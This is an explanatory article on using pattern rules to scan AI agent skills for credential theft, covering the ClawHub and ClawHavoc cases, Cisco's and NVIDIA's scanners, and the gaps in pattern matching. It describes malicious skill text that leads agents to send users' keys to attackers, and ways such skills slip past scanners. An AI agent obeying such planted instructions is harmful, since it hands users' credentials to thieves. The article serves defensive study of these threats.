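# Scanning Agent Skills for Credential Theft with Pattern Rules: What It Catches and What It Misses

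## Agent skills, stolen credentials and pattern rules

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands, reading and writing files, and calling online services. An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent one job, such as filling in PDF forms. Anyone can write a skill, and public sites called registries offer thousands for download. Some are malicious and can make the agent send a user's password, login token or API key (a string that identifies a customer to an online service) to someone who should not have it. This is called credential exfiltration. Registries and security firms try to catch such skills with scanners. The simplest scanners use pattern rules, which list suspicious words, file names and commands and specify which combinations should raise an alarm.

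Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the Agent Skills format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* on 16 October 2025 and published it as an open standard on 18 December. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, the coding agents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, among the products that support it.

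### What a skill contains and how an agent loads it

A skill needs only one file, SKILL.md, which the format's defining document, Agent Skills' *Specification*, divides into a header and a body. The header must give a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024. It may also include a licence, system requirements or an experimental list of tools that the agent may use without asking. The body holds the instructions in markdown, a plain-text format with simple marks for headings, lists and code blocks (passages set apart as program text, often commands for the agent to run). The specification does not restrict the body's format. The author may also include a `scripts/` folder of programs, a `references/` folder of further documentation, an `assets/` folder of templates, images and data, and any other files. The official validation tool checks the header and the naming conventions,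 so a skill whose instructions are entirely malicious can still pass.

Agents load all this in stages to save room in the model's context (the text the model has before it). At startup, the agent puts the name and description of every installed skill into its system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request. When the model judges that a skill fits the task, it reads all of SKILL.md. It opens the remaining files only if the task requires them. Anthropic illustrates this with a PDF skill: Claude reads the skill's main file, follows a reference to a second file about forms, and then starts on the user's request. The skill also includes a Python script that extracts form fields. Claude can run the script without loading it into context, which saves room but means the model may execute code it has never read.

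Malicious skills are dangerous largely because skills usually don't run in a sandbox. Liu and colleagues describe agents running a skill's bundled code with the agent's own permissions, which on a personal computer are commonly those of the user who started the agent. Unit 42, the threat research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a skill's logic isn't isolated from the agent's authority, so the skill can act through sessions in which the agent is already logged in. A skill's text can do as much as its code, because the model treats the text of an installed skill as instructions for its task. Liu and colleagues use the term "consent gap" for the difference between what users think they approve and what a skill goes on to do. Users accept the whole skill at once, usually without reading it, and then tire of any permission prompts that follow. When Anthropic launched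 the format, it warned of the danger and advised users to install skills only from trusted sources and to audit any others file by file.

### OpenClaw, ClawHub and skills.sh

Much of the evidence about malicious skills comes from the ecosystem around OpenClaw, an open-source assistant by the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger. It runs on the user's own machine and takes requests through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. The early literature is confusing because the software changed its name twice in a few days. OpenClaw's announcement lists the names as Clawd, Moltbot and then OpenClaw, with the first change coming after Anthropic's lawyers objected to the resemblance to "Claude". Many security reports use a fourth name, Clawdbot, which was the software's name from 2 January 2026 until it became Moltbot on 27 January. The older names still appear in file paths that both thieves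 and scanners look for.

ClawHub is OpenClaw's public registry, formerly called ClawdHub, a name that still appears in installation commands. According to The Hacker News, anyone with a GitHub account at least one week old could publish there in early February 2026. After researchers found hundreds of malicious skills that month, ClawHub began to screen uploads with VirusTotal, a service that runs files past many antivirus engines, and with a second scanner, ClawScan. On 1 June it announced that NVIDIA would help too. OpenClaw's documentation page *Skills* still tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code. OpenClaw also has a built-in scanner for dangerous code, but it runs when the software installs a skill's dependencies, whereas the ordinary command for adding a skill from ClawHub only downloads the folder.

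The registry skills.sh lists skills for agents more generally and displays audits by the security company Snyk. A risk rating in these audits can be a reasonable warning about exposure without being evidence of theft. In skills.sh's *openclaw-config* (2026), for example, Snyk rates a skill "medium" risk because its text describes installing other people's skills from ClawdHub and GitHub, which exposes the agent to unvetted content.

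### How a skill steals a credential

Every theft of this kind has a source, where the secret is stored, and a sink, where it is sent. Suppose a user has given an agent a key to a paid image service, and the key is stored in a settings file on the user's disk. A malicious skill, perhaps one for summarising videos, can include instructions to open that file and send its contents to an address the attacker controls, placed among several harmless steps. The agent has permission to do both, so the attacker doesn't have to break into anything. The Hacker News reports that a ClawHub skill named rankaj took the assistant's credentials from its settings file and sent them to a public web service for receiving test messages.

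Credential theft is hard for any scanner to detect because legitimate skills do something very similar. OpenClaw lets users store an API key for a particular skill and, during each run, places that key in its own process's environment variables (named values that programs can look up). A legitimate image skill reads the key and sends it over the network to the image service, which uses it to identify whom to bill. Reading a secret and contacting an outside address are therefore both normal. A malicious skill differs in where the secret ends up and whether the user would have agreed to send it there.

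The instruction to steal can travel in three ways:

- **Prose alone.** The body of SKILL.md asks the agent, in ordinary sentences, to read the secret and pass it on, and the agent works out the commands for itself. The folder contains no malicious code. Liu and colleagues note that attacks in natural language bypass detection at the level of code.
- **A command inside the markdown.** A code block or a line of the instructions gives the exact command to run. *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, describes a job-application skill that collected LinkedIn logins and two-factor secrets by way of a disguised shell command.
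- **A bundled script.** The theft happens in a program under `scripts/`, and SKILL.md merely tells the agent to run it, perhaps as a setup step.

These boundaries blur in practice. Ji, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cloak and Detonate* that an attacker can put a harmless-looking sentence in SKILL.md and the exfiltration logic in the script it refers to. The distinction still matters for detection. Commands and scripts have a fixed grammar and a limited set of functions for reading files and opening connections, so a rule author can list many of them, but a request in English can use any wording that the model will understand.

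In another variant, the theft happens outside the skill. The skill's documentation looks professional, but it includes a "Prerequisites" section that requires the user to install another program first. That program is malware that searches the machine for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. Most of the malicious skills in the campaign of early 2026 worked this way. In later cases that Unit 42 examined, the lure directed the agent itself to a web page with a command to run. A scanner that looks for a secret and a destination in the skill's files may find neither, because the folder contains only persuasive text and a link.

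### Static scanning and the parts of a YARA rule

Static scanning means examining a skill's files without running them or letting an agent follow them. It is safe and can be done before installation. It covers only what the files contain at that moment, so it misses the contents of a linked web page unless the scanner fetches them separately. Ji and colleagues surveyed nine skill scanners and found two basic mechanisms, which several of the tools combine. One matches patterns in the text or in the structure of the code. The other, known as an LLM judge, gives the skill to a language model for a verdict.

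People usually write text patterns as regular expressions, short formulas that each stand for a set of strings. The expression `state: (on|off)` matches only "state: on" and "state: off". The expression `md5: [0-9a-fA-F]{32}` matches "md5", a colon, a space and 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f. Both come from the documentation of YARA, a language and matching engine for pattern rules. Expressions like the second work well for finding credentials, because many services issue keys with a fixed prefix and length, but they work poorly for identifying intentions.

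A YARA rule combines such patterns into a test. YARA's manual describes two main parts, to which authors usually add a third:

- **Strings** are the patterns to search for, each with a label beginning with a dollar sign. They may be plain text, regular expressions, or sequences of bytes in hexadecimal notation. Plain text is case-sensitive unless the author adds the modifier `nocase`. Another modifier, `fullword`, demands a complete word, so that "domain" matches in "www.my-domain.com" but not in "www.mydomain.com". A third, `base64`, looks for the text in a common encoding that attackers use to disguise commands.
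- **The condition** is a true-or-false expression over those labels, and the only part that a rule cannot do without. Each label counts as true if its string occurs in the file. The author joins labels with `and`, `or` and `not`, and can also require a number of occurrences, a position in the file or a file size.
- **Metadata** holds notes such as a description, an author or a threat level. VirusTotal's *Anatomy of a rule*, from the documentation of the newer YARA-X engine, explains that the condition cannot use these values. A rule that carries the note "critical" fires on exactly the same files as it would without the note.

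A rule's condition largely determines how the rule behaves. Suppose one string matches the name of a settings file and another matches a command that sends data over the network. A rule that joins them with `or` fires on every skill that mentions either, including many legitimate ones. Using `and` instead flags fewer files, but misses theft that accesses the settings or sends the data in a way the rule's author did not list. Even when both strings match, the rule shows only that they occur in the same file, not that the secret flows into the network command or that the text recommends sending it. A paragraph warning readers never to upload the settings file can satisfy the same condition. And since YARA evaluates a condition against one file at a time, a single rule cannot match both a secret named in SKILL.md and an address in a script unless the scanner joins the files first.

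YARA was built to help malware researchers identify and classify samples, which were typically compiled programs. It also works on markdown files such as SKILL.md, because the engine can find a string in a file without knowing the file's format. The manual offers rules for malware families "or whatever you want to describe", based on textual or binary patterns, and some attacks repeatedly leave the same text behind, such as a server address, a disguised command or the path to a settings file. Security teams already used YARA, shared rules for it and had people who could write them. Cisco's skill scanner, one of the nine in the survey by Ji and colleagues, pairs YARA signatures with an optional LLM judge. The assumption that harmful content has a stable form carries over less easily to skills. Compiled malware has to contain instructions that a processor can execute, whereas an attacker can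 word a skill's instructions for the same theft in any number of ways.

### Recall, precision and the false-positive rate

Claims about scanners depend on three proportions. To see how they differ, suppose a registry holds 1,000 skills, 20 of them malicious, and a scanner flags 65.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Benign | 49 | 931 | 980 |

Recall is the share of malicious skills that the scanner flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign skills that it flags, here 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged skills that are malicious, here 16 of 65, or about 25%. A scanner that flags only one benign skill in twenty can therefore be wrong about three of every four skills it flags, because benign skills far outnumber malicious ones.

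Precision therefore depends on the collection as well as on the scanner. If *p* is the malicious share of the collection, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then

precision = *pr* / (*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

With *p* at 2%, this gives the 25% above. On a test set that is half malicious, the same scanner has a precision of 94%. A precision figure from a balanced test set should therefore not be applied to a registry.

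Liu and colleagues report 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall for their detection tool, SkillScan, measured against labels that people assigned by hand. These figures do not show how well rules alone detect theft, because SkillScan combines static rules with language-model classifiers and looks for vulnerabilities, which include careless practices such as failing to specify the exact version of a software dependency. A tool could score well on that target and still be poor at distinguishing theft from careless programming.

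Different kinds of evidence bear on different cells of the table. Reading a published rule shows which text will trigger it, but not how often real skills contain that text. Researchers who run rules over a live registry find actual thefts and can check each flagged skill, but they don't see the malicious skills that no rule flagged, so recall remains unknown. Surveys of whole registries indicate how common suspicious skills are and how much scanners disagree about them. Only benchmarks, in which every skill is labelled beforehand, provide both recall and a false-positive rate, and their value depends on the labels and on how closely the samples resemble what people really publish. Theory can establish limits that hold for any list of patterns, however long. In adversarial tests, researchers rewrite known malicious skills and scan them again to measure how much recall a scanner retains against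 an attacker who has read its rules.

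## What the published rules look for

Some skill scanners, including Cisco's *Skill Scanner* and NVIDIA's *SkillSpector*, are open source, so anyone, including attackers, can see which signs of theft they look for. These two scanners run pattern rules first and offer a language model as an optional second stage.

### From a folder of files to a verdict

A scanner first selects which files to open. Skill Scanner searches every subfolder of the skill except the internal files of Git, a version-control system, and sorts the files into Python, shell scripts, markdown, binary files and the rest. According to Cisco's *Architecture* page, it also unpacks ZIP and TAR archives, with protection against those built to expand to an enormous size. A file skipped at this stage cannot trigger a text rule. The sample settings in Cisco's *Advanced Features* guide skip image files, and NVIDIA lists text inside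 images as something SkillSpector cannot analyse.

The scanner then searches each remaining file for the strings in its rules. Skill Scanner takes rules in three forms. The simplest is a list of regular expressions in YAML, a plain-text format for settings, with an identifier, a category, a severity and a description. The second is a YARA rule, which adds the conditions described in the previous section. The third is a short Python program, which can test whatever its author can code.

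When a rule's condition is met, the scanner records a finding with the severity the rule's author chose in advance. Cisco's extension for code editors reads the severity from the rule's metadata and uses it to display the finding. The severity therefore reflects a general opinion about how serious such text tends to be, and nobody has yet assessed the particular skill.

Skill Scanner applies the user's policy before it reports anything. The policy is a file of settings that can switch rules off, raise or lower severities and merge duplicate findings. For programs that call the scanner, Cisco defines a skill as "safe" if none of the remaining findings is of high or critical severity, so a skill with four medium findings still passes. A development team can set a stricter threshold and reject anything that reaches it. DefenseClaw, the Cisco product that controls what agents may install, applies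 a second set of rules to the scanner's result to decide whether to allow, warn or block. Cisco's *Scanner policies* page lists the skill's signer and origin among the inputs to that decision, so the outcome can depend on who published a skill as well as on its text.

### One rule and four texts

The example rule below illustrates what a condition can and cannot do. It looks for a source, the file where an agent keeps its settings and keys, and a sink, a website that thieves are known to use for collecting stolen data. The file and website names are invented.

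```
rule settings_file_and_collection_site
{
    meta:
        severity = "high"
    strings:
        $source = "agent-settings.json"
        $sink = "collector.example"
    condition:
        $source and $sink
}
```

Suppose a registry contains four skills:

- Text A is a video summariser whose instructions tell the agent to open the settings file and send its contents to the collection site.
- Text B is a security guide. It names the same file and the same site in order to warn readers about them.
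- Text C is also a thief, but it asks the agent in ordinary prose to pass on the user's "saved settings", and it gives an address that is on nobody's list.
- Text D is a weather skill that reads its own key from the settings file and contacts a weather service.

| Text | Malicious | Names the file | Names the site | Flagged if both are required | Flagged on the file alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
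| A | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| C | yes | no | no | no | no |
| D | no | yes | no | no | yes |

The rule flags A and B. One of these two texts is malicious, so precision is 1/2. The rule has found one of the two malicious texts, so recall is also 1/2. To catch C, an author might loosen the rule by deleting the second requirement. The condition becomes `$source`, and the rule flags A, B and D. Precision falls to 1/3, while recall stays at 1/2.

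Loosening the rule failed to catch C because C met none of its requirements. Removing one requirement adds matches only for texts that met the other, and the only text that met just one was the honest weather skill.

Changing the condition doesn't help either, because a condition can only test which strings are present. A and B both contain the two strings, so any condition treats them the same. C contains neither, like a recipe skill, a calendar skill and most of the registry, so a condition that flagged C would also flag all of those.

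The author could add "saved settings" as another name for the source. That would match C's wording, but also that of a photo editor that restores a user's saved settings, and the next attacker may write "stored preferences" instead. To spare B, the author could exempt files that contain a warning such as "never send", but an attacker could then put the same warning in a malicious skill. The rule sets of Cisco and NVIDIA are much larger, but their authors face the same choices.

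### Cisco's Skill Scanner

Cisco keeps its built-in rules in two packs, a main one and one of "additional threat research signatures". The sample scan in Cisco's *Quick Start* guide shows the kind of thing they catch. A skill called config-analyzer produces 11 findings, three of them critical, in 0.37 seconds. The scanner reports that the skill submits data to outside servers, opens the file where Amazon's cloud tools keep their login keys, takes environment variables, and combines base64 encoding with network exfiltration. It also reports command injection, meaning that outside text can end up running as a command.

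Several of these findings flag steps in a theft that legitimate skills also perform. Cisco's *Scan Policies* page gives a rule named DATA_EXFIL_HTTP_POST as an example of one that a company might promote to critical. HTTP POST is the standard request for sending data to a web server, and a translation skill may use it to send text for translation. Eleven findings in one small skill are more worrying than one because together they resemble a complete theft, but a reviewer still has to check whether the skill sends the secret.

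Other rules concern credentials but not their theft. The same page names HARDCODED_SECRET_GENERIC, and a hard-coded secret is one that a programmer has left in the files. It endangers the account of whoever published the skill, whereas exfiltration endangers the person who installs it. The severity label doesn't separate the two, since Cisco's *Skill scanner* page for DefenseClaw gives both a hard-coded production key and a tool that contacts a known exfiltration site as examples of critical severity. Counting "critical credential findings" across a registry without checking their category will therefore mix authors' mistakes with theft.

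How much the scanner reports depends on which of three ready-made policies is in force.

| Policy | Recommended use | Hidden files treated as harmless | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Untrusted or external skills | 6 | Also reports placeholder credentials; tolerates fewer invisible characters |
| Balanced (default) | Everyday development | 35 | Filters out placeholder credentials and documentation of online services |
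| Permissive | Trusted internal skills | 83 or more | Switches some rules off and lowers the severity of some findings |

The default policy doesn't suit public registries well. Someone who downloads a stranger's skill and scans it without setting any options gets the balanced policy, although Cisco recommends the strict one for untrusted skills. The permissive policy turns off a general rule against indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent will read.

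Policies can also restrict where a rule applies. In Cisco's sample settings, a rule about running code does not fire in documentation, suspicious shell commands count for less in documentation or teaching material, and the official installer for the Rust programming language is on a list of known addresses. These exceptions are sensible, since many honest guides tell the reader to download an installer and run it at once, but a malicious "Prerequisites" section has the same form. Exceptions for documentation also spare texts like B.

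In a skill, however, the agent also acts on documentation. An agent that opens a reference file during a task may follow a command there as readily as one in SKILL.md. Other scanners also have to decide whether to exempt documentation. Aguara, which also uses YAML rules, lets rule authors add exclusions, and the example on its *Custom rules* page excludes text with the heading "documentation". Such an exclusion reduces false positives on legitimate skills, but it is safe only as long as attackers don't add the same heading to their own text, which anyone can do.

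Cisco supplements its text-pattern rules with two other analysers that run by default and, like the rules, need no network access. One compares compiled Python files with their source code, in case a skill's readable program differs from the one that will run. The other examines shell pipelines, in which the output of one command becomes the input of the next. It uses taint analysis, which marks data from a sensitive source and tracks where it goes. This can distinguish a file that merely mentions a key and a network command from one that passes the key to the command, which the worked rule couldn't do.

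The remaining analysers run only if the user requests them. The behavioural analyser follows data through Python programs and across files. Without it, a default scan relies largely on the text rules to catch a Python script that reads a key on one line and sends it twenty lines later. Another analyser looks for skills that work together, for example by relaying data from one to the next. The options also include a VirusTotal lookup for binary files, a check for descriptions that would make an agent load a skill too readily, and Cisco's own cloud service. The LLM judge reads the skill after the rules have run and receives their most serious findings as context. A second language model can then review all the findings and discard those it classifies as false alarms. According to Cisco, six of nine analysers provide some coverage of data exfiltration.

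Much of this coverage depends on the skill containing code. Text C has no shell pipeline for the taint analysis to follow, no Python program and no binary file. Among the default analysers, only the text rules apply, and they match only listed phrases. The LLM judge could recognise the request by its meaning, but benchmarks are needed to measure how reliably it does so.

Cisco is frank about these limits. Its README says "No findings ≠ no risk", and its *FAQ* says that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe, that new attacks may evade every engine, and that human review remains essential. The program's output has not always been as clear. In the *Quick Start* guide, a scan without findings prints the status "SAFE", whereas the sample in the README prints "No findings" and explains that this is no guarantee. A user who sees only "SAFE" could easily take it as a guarantee.

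Cisco argues in a later blog post, *Your Agent Trusts Things You Never Approved*, that catching malicious skills "requires judgment instead of pattern matching". Its example is an obfuscated string, which could be an exfiltration chain or a helper program compressed to save space. Cisco has a commercial interest in this argument, since the post announces a partnership with OpenAI to put stronger models into its scanners. But the example is fair, and the post still lists YARA and static patterns first among the things Skill Scanner does.

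### NVIDIA's SkillSpector

In May 2026, NVIDIA's README and its documentation page, NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation*, both counted 64 patterns in 16 categories. Many of them concern other dangers, such as abandoned software dependencies or a missing limit on the use of resources. The patterns closest to credential theft are these:

| Pattern | What it looks for | Severity | Points |
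|---|---|---|---|
| External Transmission | Sending data to outside addresses | Medium | 10 |
| File System Enumeration | Searching folders for sensitive files | Medium | 10 |
| Env Variable Harvesting | Collecting API keys and other secrets | High | 25 |
| Credential Access | Reading passwords, tokens and SSH keys (files that log a user in to other machines) | High | 25 |
| Exfiltration Commands | Instructions to send the agent's context to an outsider | High | 25 |
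| File Read to Network Exfiltration | File contents that flow into a network request | High | 25 |
| Credential Exfiltration Chain | Credentials that flow into a network request | Critical | 50 |

Only four of the 64 patterns use YARA. They look for known malware, cryptocurrency miners, hacking tools and web shells, which are programs that give an intruder control of a web server. YARA was designed for this kind of detection. The rest of the static stage uses regular expressions and analysis of program code.

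The two companies' scanners also rate skills differently. Cisco's Skill Scanner bases its "safe" label on the worst finding, while NVIDIA's SkillSpector adds up points and multiplies by 1.3 for executable scripts. A total of up to 20 means "safe", 21 to 50 means "caution", and anything higher means "do not install". A single high finding therefore makes a skill unsafe under Cisco's system but only brings it to "caution" under NVIDIA's. With six medium findings, Skill Scanner still labels the skill "safe", but SkillSpector gives it 60 points, which means "do not install".

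Under this scoring, an attack written as plain instructions gets a lower score than one written as code. Two high findings in a skill that contains only instructions score 50 points, which is still "caution". The same two findings in a script score 65, which is "do not install". The reason for the multiplier may be the finding by Liu and colleagues, which NVIDIA cites, that skills with scripts are 2.12 times as likely to contain vulnerabilities. But vulnerabilities mostly come from careless programming, and a malicious skill can steal credentials without any code.

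NVIDIA's sample report shows how much the result depends on the severity labels. It describes a script that collects environment variables and sends them to an outside server, an obvious theft. Under the severities in NVIDIA's table, the two findings listed are worth 25 and 10 points, or 45.5 in total after multiplication, which would be rated "caution". The sample labels both findings as high, which would give 65, but it prints a score of 78. The report is probably only an illustration, and in a real scan the critical pattern for credentials that flow to the network should also match and determine the result.

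That critical pattern can also flag an honest skill. Suppose text D comes with a script that reads the user's weather key from an environment variable and includes it in the request to the weather service. A credential then flows into a network request, which matches NVIDIA's description of the pattern. If the analyser follows that description, the skill gets 65 points and the advice "do not install". Tracking the data is better than checking whether two strings occur in the same file, because it would not flag text B. But it cannot distinguish A from D unless the scanner can also determine which destination should receive the key.

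Skills can collect points for far less. SkillSpector gives 25 points to a Python script that starts another program with the usual library, subprocess, so a video skill that calls a conversion tool scores 32.5 and is rated "caution" even though no secret is involved. NVIDIA recommends that publishers block the release of a skill with any high or critical finding until someone fixes the problem or formally accepts it. This works for a company that publishes its own skills and can explain each call, but a person deciding whether to install a stranger's skill has much less information.

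NVIDIA describes the static stage as having high recall and moderate precision, and puts precision at about 87% after the optional language model filters the findings. The README cites no test to support these claims. The 87% may come from Liu and colleagues, who reported 86.7% for SkillScan and whose paper the README names as the research behind the tool. If so, it measures how well a different program detects vulnerabilities.

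NVIDIA says that SkillSpector may miss patterns in languages other than English, cannot analyse compiled or encrypted code, and never runs the skill. The language limit matters particularly for instructions in prose, because a language model may well follow a request in Portuguese that a regular expression made of English words would miss. SkillSpector can also compare a skill's description with what its code does, but NVIDIA marks this check as needing SkillSpector's optional language model and rates a mismatch as only medium.

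### What each kind of pattern depends on

These tools use six types of pattern, which match the locations of secrets, destinations for data, transfer commands, encoded text, signs of concealment, and traces of known attacks. Each type of pattern works only against attackers who behave in a certain way.

Rules about **secret locations** match file paths, names of environment variables, or commands that fetch a password. Cisco's finding for the Amazon login file and NVIDIA's pattern for SSH keys are both of this kind. *YARA-X Rule Authoring*, a guide by the security company Trail of Bits, lists the command that retrieves a password from a Mac's keychain as a good indicator of credential theft. Such strings are very useful to the defender because the victim's own software determines where a secret is, and the attacker can't move it. However, these rules only work if the attacker writes the location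 down, and text C shows that an agent may not need to be told. Legitimate skills also contain these locations, so the rules produce many false alarms unless they are combined with other signs.

Attackers can evade rules that list specific **destinations** by using an unlisted site, since a new web address costs very little. DefenseClaw's rules list a public service for receiving test messages, the kind of site to which the skill rankaj sent its stolen credentials. Few weather or calendar skills have any reason to contact such a service, so a match deserves attention. NVIDIA's External Transmission pattern avoids relying on a list by covering outside addresses in general, but it therefore matches every skill that uses an online service, which is presumably why it scores only 10 points.

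Rules about **transfer commands** look for ways of sending data, such as an HTTP POST in Cisco's rule or a call to a Python networking function in NVIDIA's sample report. A rule author can list many of these, but the list helps only when the attacker includes the command in the skill. If the skill leaves the agent to write the command, it won't be in the file the scanner examines.

**Encoded text** can hide a command from both readers and the other rules. DefenseClaw looks for base64, hexadecimal text and ROT13, which replaces each letter with the one thirteen places later in the alphabet. SkillSpector flags encoded text only when a program goes on to execute it. This narrower test should produce fewer false alarms, since web pages and fonts often contain base64 for innocent reasons. Neither test catches an instruction written in plain English, because it contains no encoding.

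Signs of **concealment** include instructions in comments that a markdown viewer doesn't display, orders to ignore safety constraints, and zero-width characters, which are invisible on the screen. Cisco's sample settings set a threshold of 200 zero-width characters per file, or 50 if the file also contains code to decode them. A threshold is necessary because some writing systems and emoji use these characters legitimately. Hidden instructions are strong evidence of bad intent, since an honest author has little reason to hide text from the user. But an attacker who expects nobody to read the skill doesn't need to hide the instructions.

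**Known indicators** are traces of attacks that someone has already analysed, such as a file's hash (a short fingerprint computed from its contents) or a string found only in one malware family. VirusTotal lookups and SkillSpector's four YARA patterns work this way. Trail of Bits reproduces a narrow rule for the Mac malware ProtonRAT. The file must begin with the marker of a Mac program, contain the name of one of two code libraries, and contain one of two telltale phrases. A benign file is unlikely to meet all three requirements by accident. Markdown files have no comparable opening marker, so a rule for SKILL.md has to get its precision from the attacker's exact words, address or account name. Rules of this kind can match only what somebody has found before, and they are most useful when one attacker publishes the same server address or disguised command in hundreds of skills.

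## Malicious skills that rule scans found in 2026

The first public report of a pattern rule catching a credential-stealing skill on ClawHub appeared in late January 2026. According to the report, a YARA scan of 286 skills found one that posed as a weather tool, read the assistant's settings file and sent the contents to a web service for receiving test messages. The claim is plausible but poorly sourced. Better-documented finds followed within days, mostly from a single large campaign.

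### The weather skill

The claim comes from a post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. An agent called eudaemon_0 wrote the post and credited the scan to "Rufio", apparently another agent. Small websites then repeated the claim, including The AI Times, in *Credential Stealer Found Hidden in ClawdHub Skill Library* (2026), and Live in the Future. According to Live in the Future, the thread drew 7,909 upvotes, more than any other on the network.

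The AI Times gives neither the rule nor the skill's name or hash, so readers cannot repeat the scan or find out how many harmless skills the rule also flagged. It describes the 286 skills as the whole registry, but the security company Koi counted 2,857 on ClawHub at about the start of February. Either the registry grew tenfold in days or the scan covered only part of it. The AI Times' follow-up, *Credential Stealer Found Hiding in ClawdHub Weather Skill* (2026), reports the one skill in 286 as "a 0.3% infection rate". That rate is right only if the rule missed no malicious skills, and the scan shows only that there was at least one.

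Koi's *ClawHavoc* (2026), an audit of all 2,857 skills, provides firmer evidence of a very similar theft. Koi found that rankaj, the credential thief mentioned earlier, was also disguised as a weather tool, and published part of its code. The code defines the path of the settings file and the address of the collecting service as constants on neighbouring lines. A YARA rule that required both strings would match it if the scanner opened the file.

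The two reports describe the same disguise, the same stolen file and the same service receiving it, so they may concern the same skill. But The AI Times wrote on 30 January that ClawdHub had already removed the skill Rufio found, while Koi still included rankaj in the list of skills it sent to ClawHub for removal. There may have been two copies, or The AI Times may have been wrong about the removal.

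### ClawHavoc

Koi judged 341 of the 2,857 skills malicious and attributed 335 of those to one campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. An OpenClaw bot helped with the analysis, and the researcher Oren Yomtov checked every finding. Koi doesn't say whether it used pattern rules, so its audit is more useful as a list to test such rules against than as evidence that they work.

The campaign relied on the fake "Prerequisites" section described earlier. Its skills posed as cryptocurrency wallet trackers, YouTube summarisers, automatic updaters and misspelt versions of ClawHub's own command-line tool. The instructions told Windows users to download an archive, unlock it with a password and run the program inside. They told Mac users to copy a command from a paste site (a page for sharing text) into their terminal. An encoded part of that command fetched a script, which then fetched the malware. Koi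 identified the Mac program as Atomic macOS Stealer, which criminals rent for $500 to $1,000 a month. It collects browser passwords, SSH keys and more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

The downloaded program did the stealing, but the lure was easy to see. VirusTotal (2026) examined one of these skills and said its real behaviour was obvious to anyone who read SKILL.md. OpenSourceMalware, a threat-intelligence site, found its first malicious skill within a few minutes and reports in *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) that many payloads were "visible in plain text in the first paragraph". It saw no evidence at the time that any security tool was checking the registry.

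The campaign was also repetitive. OpenSourceMalware counted 386 malicious skills, 354 of them from a single account that repeatedly published the same skill with a few random characters added to the name. In the later wave, 353 skills sent victims to one of two downloads, so two short strings could have identified nearly all of them. A text rule could also have matched the archive's password, which kept antivirus software from looking inside.

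OpenSourceMalware's total appears to include tesla-skill, which its own table marks as not malicious but which came from the publisher of a malicious skill. Counting by account is a sensible way to decide what to remove, but it is less suitable for labeling skills to measure a scanner, because a rule that correctly passed the harmless skill would count as having missed a malicious one.

Six of Koi's 341 skills fell outside ClawHavoc. Three required a fake authentication program, and their Mac version contacted the same server as the main campaign. Two others, better-polymarket and polymarket-all-in-one, correctly looked up odds on a betting market, but one line of their code gave an outsider control of the machine. In a second post, VirusTotal (2026) describes the main file as more than 460 lines of well-structured Python that would look safe to a developer scrolling through it. A text rule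 checks every line, so a rule for commands that download a script and immediately run it could have caught the malicious one.

The sixth, rankaj, was the only skill that Koi classed as credential exfiltration. All but a few of the 341 skills were lures for malware, so finding them is weak evidence that rules can find skills that tell an agent to send its keys elsewhere.

### Broad rules, then a narrow one

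"Skill Issues", a post on cantpwn.com dated 1 February 2026, describes the best-documented use of YARA against the campaign. The scan covered about 2,700 ClawHub skills, using broad rules to find something suspicious and then a narrow rule to find every copy of it.

The scan's code is in the repository *skill-issues*. Its developer, cochaviz, says the program downloads each SKILL.md or SOUL.md (a similar file that sets out an agent's character), runs the chosen YARA rules over it and shows the line and column of every matching string. A reviewer can then go straight to the suspicious passage. cochaviz warns that the code is experimental and was generated, presumably by a language model.

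The broad rules looked for three things:

- **Destinations** to which thieves often send stolen data.
- **Paste sites**, where an attacker can leave a command for the victim to fetch.
- **Jailbreak-like phrases**, meaning wording of the sort people use to make a language model ignore its restrictions.

These rules produced many false alarms, but some matches led to the same fake prerequisite in one skill after another, and this repetition exposed the campaign.

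The author then wrote a rule from the campaign's indicators. It matched 348 skills, about 13% of the collection, including 327 of the 335 ClawHavoc skills that Koi had listed, a recall of 97.6%.

| Source | Skills examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, first report | 2,857 | 341 malicious, 335 of them ClawHavoc |
| "Skill Issues", 1 February | about 2,700 | 348 matches, 327 of them on Koi's ClawHavoc list |
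| OpenSourceMalware, by 3 February | not given | 386 malicious, 354 of them from one account |
| Koi, 16 February | over 10,700 | 824 malicious |

The eight skills that the rule didn't match may not all be true misses. Koi examined a slightly larger collection, so the program may not have downloaded some of the eight.

The rule's precision is also uncertain, because 21 of its 348 matches were not on Koi's list. Precision was 94% if all 21 were false alarms and 100% if they all belonged to ClawHavoc. The true figure is probably closer to 100%, because Koi's list was incomplete. It lacks two copies of the automatic updater that OpenSourceMalware names, both from the account behind most of the campaign.

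### What the 97.6% measures

Whoever wrote the narrow rule had already seen the campaign when choosing the strings. Koi had grouped the 335 skills together because they used nearly identical tactics. The rule and the list it was tested on are therefore based on much the same traces, and the high score mainly reflects how little the attacker varied the text.

The narrow rule could have lower recall on new attacks than on ClawHavoc. Suppose another attacker had published 335 malicious skills the following week, with different wording and a different server. The rule might have matched none of them, and its recall over both campaigns would then have been 327 out of 670, or 49%.

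Unit 42 describes a separate group of skills from early 2026 that stole the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets and sent them out through Telegram's bot API. These skills shared no servers with the main campaign, so a rule made from ClawHavoc's addresses could not match them. The program also collected only SKILL.md and SOUL.md, so it could not detect the malicious line in better-polymarket, which was in a Python file.

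The narrow rule is still useful. It let one person pick out hundreds of copies that nobody had time to read individually, and it could do the same for copies hosted elsewhere. Trend Micro found that after ClawHub took down a set of skills that largely overlapped with Koi's, the code was still in ClawHub's GitHub repository and the skills were also available on other sites, including skills.sh.

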